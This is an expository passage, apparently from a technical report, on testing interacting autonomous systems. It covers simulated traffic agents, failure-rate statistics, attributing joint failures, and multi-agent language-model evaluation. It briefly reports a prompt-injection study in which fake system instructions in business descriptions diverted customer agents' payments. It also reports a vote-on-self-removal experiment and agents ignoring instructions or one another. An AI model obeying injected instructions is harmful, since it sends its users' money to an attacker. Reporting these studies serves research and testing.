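Reactive agents change their behaviour in response to the system under test. The standard rule-based one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the car ahead and s* its target distance. The constant a sets how strongly the car accelerates, and δ sets how its acceleration falls as it nears its target speed. With a = 1.5 m/s², v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 15 metres, a car 30 metres behind the next one accelerates at 0.8 m/s². If another car moves in 7.5 metres ahead, the car behind brakes at 4.8 m/s².

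*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) explains that nuPlan's IDM cars do not perceive vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they ignore a car that is trying to merge, then brake too hard once it has merged. They also leave large gaps and yield early, which makes driving among them easier. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) describes replayed road users as far too aggressive and IDM cars as too accommodating.

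Learned agents get their behaviour from recordings. One of them, SMART, works much like a language model, but predicts each road user's next half-second of movement instead of the next word. In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, it received everyone's new positions after each half-second, so its cars could respond to a lane change already under way. The team always used the most probable movement, which made the simulation deterministic but removed some of the variety. If drivers yield in 70% of such encounters, a simulated driver that always makes the most probable movement will yield every time, and the tester will never see the 30% of cases where drivers don't yield.

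| Simulated traffic | What it responds to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | Hits cautious cars and lets pushy ones in |
| IDM | Mainly the vehicle ahead in its lane | Yields early, notices merging cars late |
| Learned | All nearby traffic | Small errors build up, and some cars leave the road |

A simulation with reactive traffic may still include road users who do not react. nuPlan does not make pedestrians and cyclists react, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A test that uses its standard reactive traffic therefore cannot show whether a pedestrian would step back when the car keeps coming.

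### How to score realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition that the self-driving company Waymo started in 2023. For each scene, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The simulation must take in the updated scene ten times a second, so entrants cannot write out all eight seconds in advance.

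Montali and colleagues define realistic agents as those that match the distribution of real driving. The score therefore depends on how probable the recorded events are, as estimated from the 32 simulated versions. As a simplified example, suppose a recorded driver turned a corner at 5 metres per second. If 8 of the 32 simulated drivers took it at about that speed, the estimated probability of the real event is about 0.25. If all 32 took it at 9 metres per second, the probability is close to zero. Scoring by distance from the recorded path would instead penalize every reasonable alternative to what the driver did.

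*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists the nine measures in the 2024 version:

- movement: speed, acceleration, and the same two quantities for turning;
- interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision;
- use of the road: driving off it, and distance to its edge.

A weighted average combines these into one realism score between 0 and 1, but even real traffic does not score 1. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, applied the 2024 version to 1,000 interaction-heavy scenes. The recorded traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM 0.67 and random movement 0.41. IDM's score is therefore about two thirds of the way from random movement to real traffic, and SMART's is about 85% of the way.

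Agents that keep a constant velocity score 0.3985 on the 2025 leaderboard, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for a rival. The rival's paper, *RLFTSim* (2026), notes that the 2025 version uses different weights and adds a measure of traffic-light violations, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

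A higher realism score does not necessarily mean safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often than agents that scored 0.725. Recordings are also limited to how people responded to what the car actually did, so collecting more of the same kind cannot show a tester how people would have responded to a planner that drives differently.

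### Does different traffic change the ranking?

Hagedorn and colleagues ran established nuPlan planners among IDM cars and then among SMART cars, and nearly all the scores were lower with SMART. On the standard set of 1,090 scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed dropped from 93 to 89 and the imitation-trained Diffusion Planner from 83 to 78. The rankings changed little, although the team concludes that IDM traffic distorts them. Among the 13 planners in the team's table, only one pair strictly changed places on the standard set, and only two pairs did on a harder set of 280 scenes.

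The planners' ranking changed much more in dense traffic. In ten lane-change scenes with added cars, the plain IDM planner rose from fourth place to first because the planners above it scored much lower. The score of CaRL, which had trained among IDM cars, fell from 66 to 29. Ten scenes are too few for a reliable ranking, but the large drops suggest that some planners relied on other cars making room.

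Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic, and on the same hard set their results went in a different direction:

| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM, then learned traffic | Peng and colleagues: IDM, then learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76, then 74 | 75, then 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68, then 63 | 69, then 76 |
| PlanTF, trained by imitation | 59, then 58 | 60, then 73 |
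| Recorded human driver | 69, then 64 | 69, then 86 |

The two teams' scores with IDM agree closely, so the learned traffic is the most likely source of the difference. Peng and colleagues let a car react only if it was among those interacting most strongly with the planner's car, and they replayed the rest. The recorded human driver's score jumped to 86, which suggests that their traffic stayed close to the original recording. That would favour planners that imitate recorded drivers. On an easier, random set of scenes, their top three planners stayed in the same order.

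*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) suggests that the scoring may also partly explain the shifts that the two teams found. It argues that some parts of the score reward staying close to what the human driver did. As traffic becomes more reactive, the human's path becomes harder to follow, and a planner can lose points for leaving it even if it drives well.

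Distelzweig and colleagues tested four existing planners in eight kinds of traffic, including replay, IDM, SMART, and aggressive and cautious drivers. The planners ranked in the same order in all eight. The order changed when the scenes were random instead of interaction-heavy, with PDM-Closed overtaking a planner trained in self-play. The margins also depended on the traffic. In the interaction-heavy scenes, the self-play planner led the next-best planner by 26 points when the surrounding traffic was copies of itself, but by only 1 point in replayed traffic.

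A ranking of planners that stays the same across several traffic models is better evidence than one from a single model. But none of the three teams ran its planners on a real road, so when the rankings disagree, nobody knows which is right.

### Checking a prediction on a track

To find out, testers have to compare simulated encounters with physical ones. For two cars merging on a test track, this could take five steps:

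1. Choose a measure, such as the smallest gap between the cars, and write down its predicted distribution before anyone drives.
2. Run the encounter many times on the track, recording the actual speeds and starting positions.
3. Run the simulation again from those recorded starts, so that a car that set off late does not look like an error in the model.
4. Compare the two distributions.
5. Limit the claim to the speeds, weather and partners in the trials.

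One real run can be enough to reveal a large error in a simulation, as it was in the test of eight cars on adaptive cruise control. But a run that matches the simulation is only weak confirmation, because a poor model can also match a single run.

Comparing averages is not enough either, because the spread can differ. Suppose the smallest gap averages 12 metres both in simulation and on the track, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in simulation and 4 on the track. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the gap falls below 4 metres about three times in 100,000 simulated runs but more than twice in 100 real ones, so the simulator underestimates this risk by a factor of about 700.

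The choice of statistical test also matters. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common general-purpose method, measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which here is 16 percentage points. With 40 track runs and a very large number of simulated ones, the observed difference must reach about 21 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss the problem. A test of the spread alone would usually detect it with about a dozen track runs.

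The distributions of results from the track and the simulation can also match in ordinary driving even though the simulated partner responds wrongly to something unusual. Testers can check for this by deliberately changing one car's behaviour. For example, they could make the merging car brake harder than normal in half the runs, then compare how soon and how hard the other car brakes on the track and in simulation.

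The same steps apply to drones, where the distance between them is an important limit on the claim. A model that matches the behaviour of two real drones passing 10 metres apart may fail at 2 metres, where the air from one drone's rotors pushes the other. If the drones in the trials never came closer than 10 metres, the claim should not cover shorter distances.

### Real vehicles with simulated partners

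*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) mentions vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect a simulation to a real vehicle. For example, a real car might drive on an empty track while a computer adds other cars to its sensor data. The brakes, tyres and computing delays are real, and a collision with a simulated car damages nothing.

The connection has to work in both directions, because simulated cars that do not receive the real car's measured position cannot react to it and are another replay. The data must also arrive quickly, because at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a position that arrives 0.1 seconds late is 2 metres out. Engineers may send the simulated cars' positions straight to the planner. This is simpler than producing realistic camera images, but the test then leaves out any failure to detect those cars.

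Two real drones can simulate a close encounter while flying 100 metres apart, if each receives the other's position shifted by 100 metres. This tests both drones' real software and motors, although neither is affected by the other's rotor wash. When a real vehicle is tested with a simulated partner, the partner's behaviour is still only as realistic as its model. Such a test therefore improves the evidence about the real vehicle more than the evidence about the interaction.

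### Why the same scenario can pass and then fail

A simulated result may not recur even in the same simulator. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Apollo, the driving system in the DoppelTest experiments. Eight test generators produced 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision on the first run. *DeFT* then reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) occurred in every rerun.

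In one scenario, Apollo's car had to get around a stationary vehicle near a second car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up beside it, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the waiting car.

Apollo's planner is deterministic, so identical inputs always produce the same plan. But separate programs handle the car's position, traffic lights and predictions about other road users, and each sends its messages at its own pace. The planner uses the latest message from each. If one message arrives slightly later than in the previous run, the planner may have different inputs and choose another path. If the other road user reacts to the car, even a small change in that path can alter its response, which changes the planner's next input.

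Huai and colleagues' tool records the messages and reconstructs what the planner had received each time it made a plan. Feeding those inputs back to the planner reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions, on every replay. This is very useful for repairing the planner, but it does not show how often each collision would happen, because the replay fixes the timing that made the outcome vary.

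If a scenario fails in 20% of runs, a single rerun after a useless change will pass 80% of the time, so developers can easily mistake luck for a repair. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. The failure rate may also differ in the real car, whose computer has its own delays, so the tester should treat the 20% as the rate on the test computer only.

### What a second simulator adds

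Running a scenario in two simulators can expose errors peculiar to one of them. Biagiola and colleagues tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and reported a failure only when both agreed. Requiring agreement predicted failures in a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. The vehicle was a one-sixteenth-scale electric car driving without other traffic, so the study supports the method for lane-keeping but not for interactions. The digital twin used for comparison was also a simulation.

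Requiring two simulators to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scenarios would fail in reality, and each simulator detects 80% of those and wrongly reports 10% of the rest. One simulator reports about 114 failures, of which 16 are real. If the simulators' errors are independent, they agree on about 23 failures, of which 13 are real. If half of each simulator's false alarms instead come from a traffic model that both use, they agree on about 65 failures, of which only 13 are real.

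Cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) don't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, so agreement between simulators that use the same IDM cars adds no evidence about how real drivers react to those vehicles. A second simulator is more informative about interactions if its traffic model was developed separately.

Disagreement between simulators can show which scenarios need the more detailed one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one. A tester who relies on the fast simulator will waste time on failures that appear only there and miss failures that appear only in the detailed one. The program therefore learns to predict when the two will agree, and uses the detailed simulator for the remaining scenarios. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used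 only that simulator. However, neither simulator is the real road, so this method cannot reveal a failure that both miss.

### What 300 runs without a failure establish

The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, after n random encounters without a failure, is known as the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of n clean runs at failure rate p to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 runs and no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. One failure in the 300 runs raises that upper bound to about 1.6%.

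The runs must be independent samples of the encounters the claim covers. Thirty scenarios repeated ten times each make 300 runs, but if the scenario mostly determines the outcome, they provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 10%. The software must also stay the same throughout. If developers fix a fault after run 200, only the last 100 runs count as evidence about the new version.

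The bound on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of partners that were simulated. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play planner had an at-fault collision rate near zero when driving among copies of itself, but the rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Three hundred runs among copies without an at-fault collision would have been accurate evidence about driving with copies but very misleading about driving with IDM cars.

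Suppose track trials show that the simulator is accurate for 95% of the encounters on a particular road, and nobody has tested the other 5%. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate in the tested part is below 1%, but in the untested part it could be anything up to 100%. The most that a tester can claim for the whole road is a failure rate below

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%.

A million more clean runs would not bring this below 5%, whereas track trials that cover half of the untested encounters could.

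## How is a joint failure traced to one of the systems?

When a failure recurs in trials, the group's score is rarely enough to decide what to change. Suppose two robots carry tables together and deliver 12 an hour when the warehouse expected 20. The score would be 12 whether the first robot is slow, the second is slow, or both are quick but each keeps stopping to let the other lead.

Asking which system is at fault can mean three different things:

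- Which system caused the failure, in the sense that a different system in its place would have prevented it or made it rarer?
- Which system broke a rule that it was supposed to follow?
- Which system would be cheapest to change so that the failure stops?

Whether a system's action caused a failure, whether it broke a rule, and whether that system is the easiest one to change can have different answers. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew's descent against their TCAS advisory was a cause of the collision, but the contradictory guidance makes it hard to say whether they broke a rule. A change to the TCAS logic could also have prevented the collision, but it would have been expensive because every equipped aircraft needed new software. In the case of the two doorway robots, neither broke a rule and changing either would clear the doorway, so the practical choice is to change whichever robot its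 maker can update more easily.

### Swapping one system at a time

The replacement test looks for the cause. The tester reruns the failing scenario with one system swapped for a reference system, whose behaviour in that role is already known and acceptable. The previous release of the same software often serves. For two systems, A and B, the test has four parts:

1. Run A and B together many times from the same start, and measure how often they fail.
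2. Replace A with a reference system and repeat, leaving B free to react.
3. Put A back and replace B.
4. Replace both.

If the two reference systems fail as often as A and B did, the cause is probably an impossible scenario or faulty test equipment.

EUROCONTROL's simulations of the Überlingen collision were in effect replacement tests. One replaced the real crews with simulated crews that obeyed their first advisories, and another replaced the reversal logic with the newer version. Either change could prevent the collision, so the tests identified two causes, the crew's response and the logic. Replacement tests can identify more than one cause because a failure that needs two conditions disappears when either one is removed.

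The result can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose car A keeps left, car B keeps right, and they collide. If the reference car keeps right, replacing A prevents the collision and replacing B does not, so the test points to A. If the reference car keeps left, the same test points to B. A very cautious reference can also hide a fault in its partner, because a car that follows at 80 metres will rarely hit one that brakes too hard. Testers should try more than one reference and report which they used. DoppelTest ran copies of one driving system, so any fault lay in the shared software and there was no need to choose between cars.

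### When most failures come from the combination

In an invented example, two carmakers each release new software, and a tester measures how often a merge fails with each combination:

| | B is the reference | B is new |
|---|---|---|
| **A is the reference** | 1% | 2% |
| **A is new** | 2% | 11% |

Together, the two new systems, A and B, raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide such a total among the members of a group. To calculate it, testers add the members one at a time, record how much each changes the result, and average each member's changes over every possible order. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the rate by 1 point, and the other then raises it by 9. Each system's share is therefore (1 + 9)/2 = 5 points.

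Most of the rise, however, occurs only when both are new. If v₀ is the failure rate with two reference systems, v_A and v_B the rates with one new system, and v_AB the rate with both, the interaction is

v_AB − v_A − v_B + v₀ = 11 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 8 points.

Each Shapley value consists of the 1 point that a system adds by itself and half of these 8. The equal split is a rule about fairness, and no experiment could show that 4 of the points really belong to A. Quite different situations can also produce the same Shapley values:

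| | Failures mostly from the combination | Failures from each system separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only A new | 2% | 6% |
| Only B new | 2% | 6% |
| Both new | 11% | 11% |
| Shapley value of each | 5 points | 5 points |
| Interaction | 0.08, or 8 points | 0 points |
| Reduction from replacing A alone | 9 points | 5 points |

The last row matters most for repair. In the original example, reverting either system to its reference version removes 9 of the 10 points, and reverting both removes only one more, so it makes sense to revert whichever is cheaper. A manager who read the Shapley values as the benefit of each repair would expect fixing A to remove 5 points and might pay to fix both. The carmakers could also keep their new software and agree on a convention for which car goes first. If that removed the whole interaction and nothing else, the failure rate would fall to 3%.

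These rates don't show which system should have behaved differently. If a standard requires cars to signal before they merge and A does not, A's maker is responsible, even if changing B would be cheaper. If both cars follow the standard, the standard probably has a gap. The Shapley value is more useful for sharing the cost of a repair, because its shares add up to the whole rise, while the reductions from replacing each system add up to 18 points, which is more than the rise.

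The interaction is also harder to measure than a single failure rate because it combines the errors of four estimates. With 1,000 runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point interaction is about ±2.4 points. With 100 runs of each, it is about ±7.5 points, so the tester could barely rule out an interaction of zero.

The full calculation needs many more tests as the group grows. Ten systems, each either new or a reference, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Testing only the combinations with at most two new systems reduces this to 56, but misses failures that occur only when three or more new systems run together.

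### What each system has to record

Replacement tests show which system matters, but a developer also needs to know what went wrong inside it. Haugh and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decision into perception, reasoning and action selection, and argue that testers must be able to tell which of these failed. This requires measuring the system's internal states, which they call "cognitive instrumentation".

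For a collision during a merge, the useful records are:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Observations | Whether the merging car detected the car behind |
| Messages, as sent and as received | Whether an offer to make room arrived late or changed on the way |
| Predictions about partners | Whether the merging car expected the other to make room |
| Plans, including rejected ones | Whether a safer plan was available |
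| Software versions and settings | Which systems actually met |

Suppose the merging car measured the other car's distance and speed correctly, predicted a 90% chance that the other car would make room, and merged. If cars in that position usually don't make room, the prediction was at fault. If the merging car instead predicted only a 10% chance and merged anyway, the fault lies in how it weighs risks. The two collisions look identical from outside. Some systems can report their own reasons, but Haugh and colleagues point out that testers have to check those reports against the system's internal states.

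The records must also share a clock. Suppose one car changes lanes and another then brakes. If the first car's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead, the combined log can show the braking first, which makes it look like the cause of the lane change.

The log should include the version of every system in the group, because a new model version can fundamentally change how the whole group behaves, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Richard and colleagues report that developers can trace a change in behaviour to an item in a system's memory only if the item's source was recorded when the system stored it, and that developers rarely keep such records.

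Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing records affect the tracing of failures. They collected 220 failures from three systems built on language models and used a program to identify the responsible component and the decisive step. With full logs, it found the component in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. The proportional drop was larger for the step, probably because an output can look reasonable until one sees the instructions it was supposed to follow.

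### Why one log cannot show what a partner would have done

Replaying the logged inputs can reproduce a planner's bad plan, as it did with Apollo, and show whether a repaired planner makes a better one. But the log contains only the partner's responses to what the system actually did.

Suppose car A merged without signalling and car B hit it. A's developers change the software so that A signals and waits a second before merging. They cannot learn from the log whether B would have made room, because B never saw the signal. Replaying the log in a simulator would not help, because B would repeat its recorded movements whatever A did.

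To find out, testers have to run B's software or a model they have checked against B. If B belongs to a competitor, its maker can run it on its own computers and exchange only observations and actions, much as the drone suppliers take part in common tests without sharing code. The testers also need many runs, because B may not respond the same way each time.

Richard and colleagues describe a similar limit for agents built on language models. A trace can show which memories, tools and messages were involved when an agent's behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. Replaying recorded responses reproduces the recorded configuration, which may differ from the system in service. One remedy they describe is to alter the agent's memory while keeping its tools and surroundings the same, which is a replacement test within a single system.

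### How groups of language-model agents fail

Groups of language-model agents mostly coordinate in ordinary text, so people can read their logs. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used about 150 such logs to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- Specification failures include disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing the conversation history.
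- Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.
- Verification failures include checking the result badly or not at all.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 logs to test whether people could apply the categories consistently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so if guessing would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed 94% of the time. That agreement is high, but 15 logs is a small sample, and recognizing a type of failure is easier than finding where it began.

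*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports lower agreement on a related task. Its three annotators sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST and chose the earliest point where a repair could help. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62, measured with a version of kappa for three people, and all three chose the same point in 74% of cases.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private. It reports failures that MAST does not cover, such as an "undiscovered capability". Three MAST modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise among these agents.

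Repairing a later mistake may be more useful than repairing the first visible one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Failures to correct errors and to reach a sound joint decision were more common than isolated first-round mistakes, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. For example, an agent may have abandoned a correct first answer because the majority disagreed. Replacing the agent that made the first error might help, but so might a better rule for handling disagreement.

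### Can a language model find the responsible agent?

*MAESTRO* (2026) observes that failed runs often finish without an error message. Reading long logs by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures in which people had marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

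*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy because a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If four agents share 40 steps equally, picking a step at random identifies the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5% of the time.

Later results are better. *AgenTracer*, presented at ICLR 2026, trained a small model on failures labelled by rerunning altered logs and by planting errors. On Who&When, it outperformed much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best method that could only read the logs averaged 65.9% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 30.3% in identifying the step. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised these figures to 66.7% and 33.3%. In both cases the method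 was given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy was 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns.

These figures come from different failures than Zhang and colleagues used, so they are not an exact measure of progress since 2025. Accuracy on the same failures fell to 17% without the richer logs, so the logs account for part of the difference.

Part of the remaining error may come from asking which one agent caused a failure when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 7. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the group could still have recovered until then. Another annotator might reasonably blame the agent that invented the fact. Replacing either agent would have prevented the failure, just as replacing either car removed most of the failures in the merging example. *Rethinking Failure Attribution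 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides 289 expert-labelled cases that allow several attributions of one failure.

Researchers can also create failures whose origin they know. To build *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 collection of 12,326 failed runs, researchers repeated successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then introduced an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. This is close to a replacement test on a single step, but chance can still cause some of the failures. If a group would have failed in 10% of continuations without the error and fails in 60% with it, up to one in six of the failures they kept might have happened anyway.

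Planted errors can be too easy to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs with planted errors, all by an agent playing a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple classifier found it in every run by looking at the words of each step separately, without checking whether the step contradicted anything earlier. Planting the error had also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at the faulty step in all but one run.

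Models trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. They had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would not help a developer with an ordinary failure. The general-purpose models lost at most 9 points, so their lower scores are better evidence that they can find errors. The game had only one agent, so the scores do not show whether a model can identify which of several agents caused a failure.

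In another test from the same study, GPT-4.1 had to name all the faulty agents in each of 600 conversations. It named exactly the right set in 20.7% of them, while blaming every agent was right in only 1.5%. But on a common score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 got 50.0% and blaming every agent got 49.2%. A developer who saw only that score could not tell that GPT-4.1's diagnoses were more useful than blaming every agent.

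At these levels of accuracy, an automatic diagnosis is best used to decide which replacement to try first. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) provides a method for this that returns a set of steps, rather than a single guess, designed to contain the decisive error with a chosen probability. The developer can then correct each suspected step and rerun the group from there. One success is weak evidence if the group often succeeds without the correction. For example, if the group completes the task in 40% of reruns without a correction and 80% with one, the developer needs about 23 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

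## What changes when the interacting systems are language-model agents?

Failures in groups of language-model agents are hard to trace partly because the agents usually exchange ordinary text, which one agent generates during the run and another has to interpret. Drone suppliers, by contrast, exchange blocks of airspace in a standardized format. A shop's purchasing agent might write to a supplier's agent, "We're nearly out of the blue ones, can you send the usual by Friday?" Testers could try every product code on an order form, but they cannot list every message the purchasing agent might write. A 50-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions. Almost all are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to try.

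### Text as an interface

When an input has too many values to test, testers normally group the values that should have the same effect and try a few from each group. This is risky with text, because a small change in a message can have a large effect in one situation and almost none in another.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used 5,760 simulated ballots to measure how a short added note affects an agent's vote. On each ballot, an agent had to vote on a law that would permanently remove one member of its group, sometimes the voter itself. The law and the ballot form stayed the same, but the note varied. It might appeal to the agent's duty to the community or to its own interest. A single sentence could move the share of agents that approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

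The notes meant different things, so some change in the votes was to be expected. But the effect also depended on how well stocked the group's simulated fishing lake was, which is a bigger problem for a tester. Approval of self-removal differed by at most 9 percentage points across five versions of the ballot when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 when the lake could not feed everyone. A tester who compared the wordings only with a full lake would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

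Text can also contain instructions, so a message can change what the receiving agent is trying to do, whereas a wrong temperature reading misleads the receiving system about one quantity. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) let simulated businesses put fake system instructions in their own descriptions. These attacks often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the customer agents were built on GPT-4o, but had almost no effect on agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a message with one model therefore reveals little about its effect on another.

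Designers can make part of the interface testable by using fixed fields. In the Magentic market, offers and payments have fixed fields for details such as items and prices, while descriptions and other messages are free text. Testers can check the fixed fields much as InterUSS checks flight requests. But an agent that misunderstands the conversation can still put the wrong quantity in a valid field.

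### Memory, open-ended actions and chance

Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's memory can change its behaviour without any declared update. When two agents interact, both memories matter. A supplier's agent that has recorded three late payments may answer an order differently from one that has recorded none. A tester can make trials comparable by saving each agent's memory and restoring it before every trial. If the saved memories are always empty, however, the trials cover only agents that have just entered service. Four typical memories for each agent, such as one from an ordinary month and one from after a dispute, already give 16 combinations.

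The agents' actions are also more open-ended than those of most robots. A robot at a doorway can wait or advance, while an agent with a web browser and a company account might cancel an order, buy from a competitor or write to the supplier's manager. A list of forbidden actions will omit some of these, so a better oracle checks the result. For an order, it could check that the goods arrived, that the shop paid once, and that no other account changed.

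Chance variation can spread from one agent to the rest. In the simulated market of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first agent's opening price varied widely between runs, and later offers from both sides of the market clustered around it. The outcome of a run with 20 agents may therefore depend largely on one agent's opening price, and adding more agents would not average out this variation.

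### Cooperation with unfamiliar agents

The Concordia contest applied the resident and visitor tests of Melting Pot to agents that negotiate in words. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the 2024 competition, in which 25 teams submitted agents. There were five types of game:

- merchants haggle over prices;
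- friends with different tastes choose a pub;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- reality-show contestants talk, then choose whether to cooperate.

Agents describe what they are trying to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens. Developers practised with public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners, and the best entries then played one another. Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared the software each team built around it.

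Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible result in a scenario to 1 for the best, and the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. When a scenario required a skill such as persuasion, negotiation or following a convention, the average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower. Several participants reported much higher scores during practice than in the final evaluation, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios.

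Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of whether later models can cooperate with strangers. Using one model for every team was fair to those with small budgets, but it made the partners less varied. The finalists were unfamiliar with each other's software but shared an underlying model and possibly its tendencies, while agents from competing companies may share neither.

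### A market run by agents

Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built Magentic Marketplace to study many agents buying and selling at once. In the larger of its two markets, 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents. A customer agent receives a request, such as one for a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. It searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

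The oracle is a formula:

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a complete order at $18 yields $40 − $18 = $22. A $15 order from a restaurant without the requested live music yields −$15. The researchers generated the customers and businesses themselves, so they can calculate the best possible result, which nobody can do in a real market.

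When each customer agent received the three best matches, agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. They did worse when they had to search. Extending the list of search results from 3 to 100 businesses lowered total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list should have helped, since a customer agent could ignore the extra businesses. Even then, most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses.

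Part of the explanation may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but in one setting GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first offer doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good, so testers should also include trials in which a better offer arrives later.

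A test that gives one agent a fixed list of options could miss a tendency to accept the first offer that arrives. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels displayed together. Five of them, all small, picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to more than the order. But because the models saw all the hotels at once, they did not have to decide whether to wait for another offer. In the Magentic experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose almost evenly among identical businesses when only their position in the search results varied, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer to arrive every time.

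The Magentic figures come from five runs of each experiment with models from 2024 and 2025. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), by researchers behind the platform, calls it an open question whether such patterns come from the structure of the market or from particular models and prompts. Rerunning the same market with new models would help answer it. If very different models all take the first offer, the market's design is the more likely cause, and its operator could try showing agents several offers at once.

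### Sharing a lake

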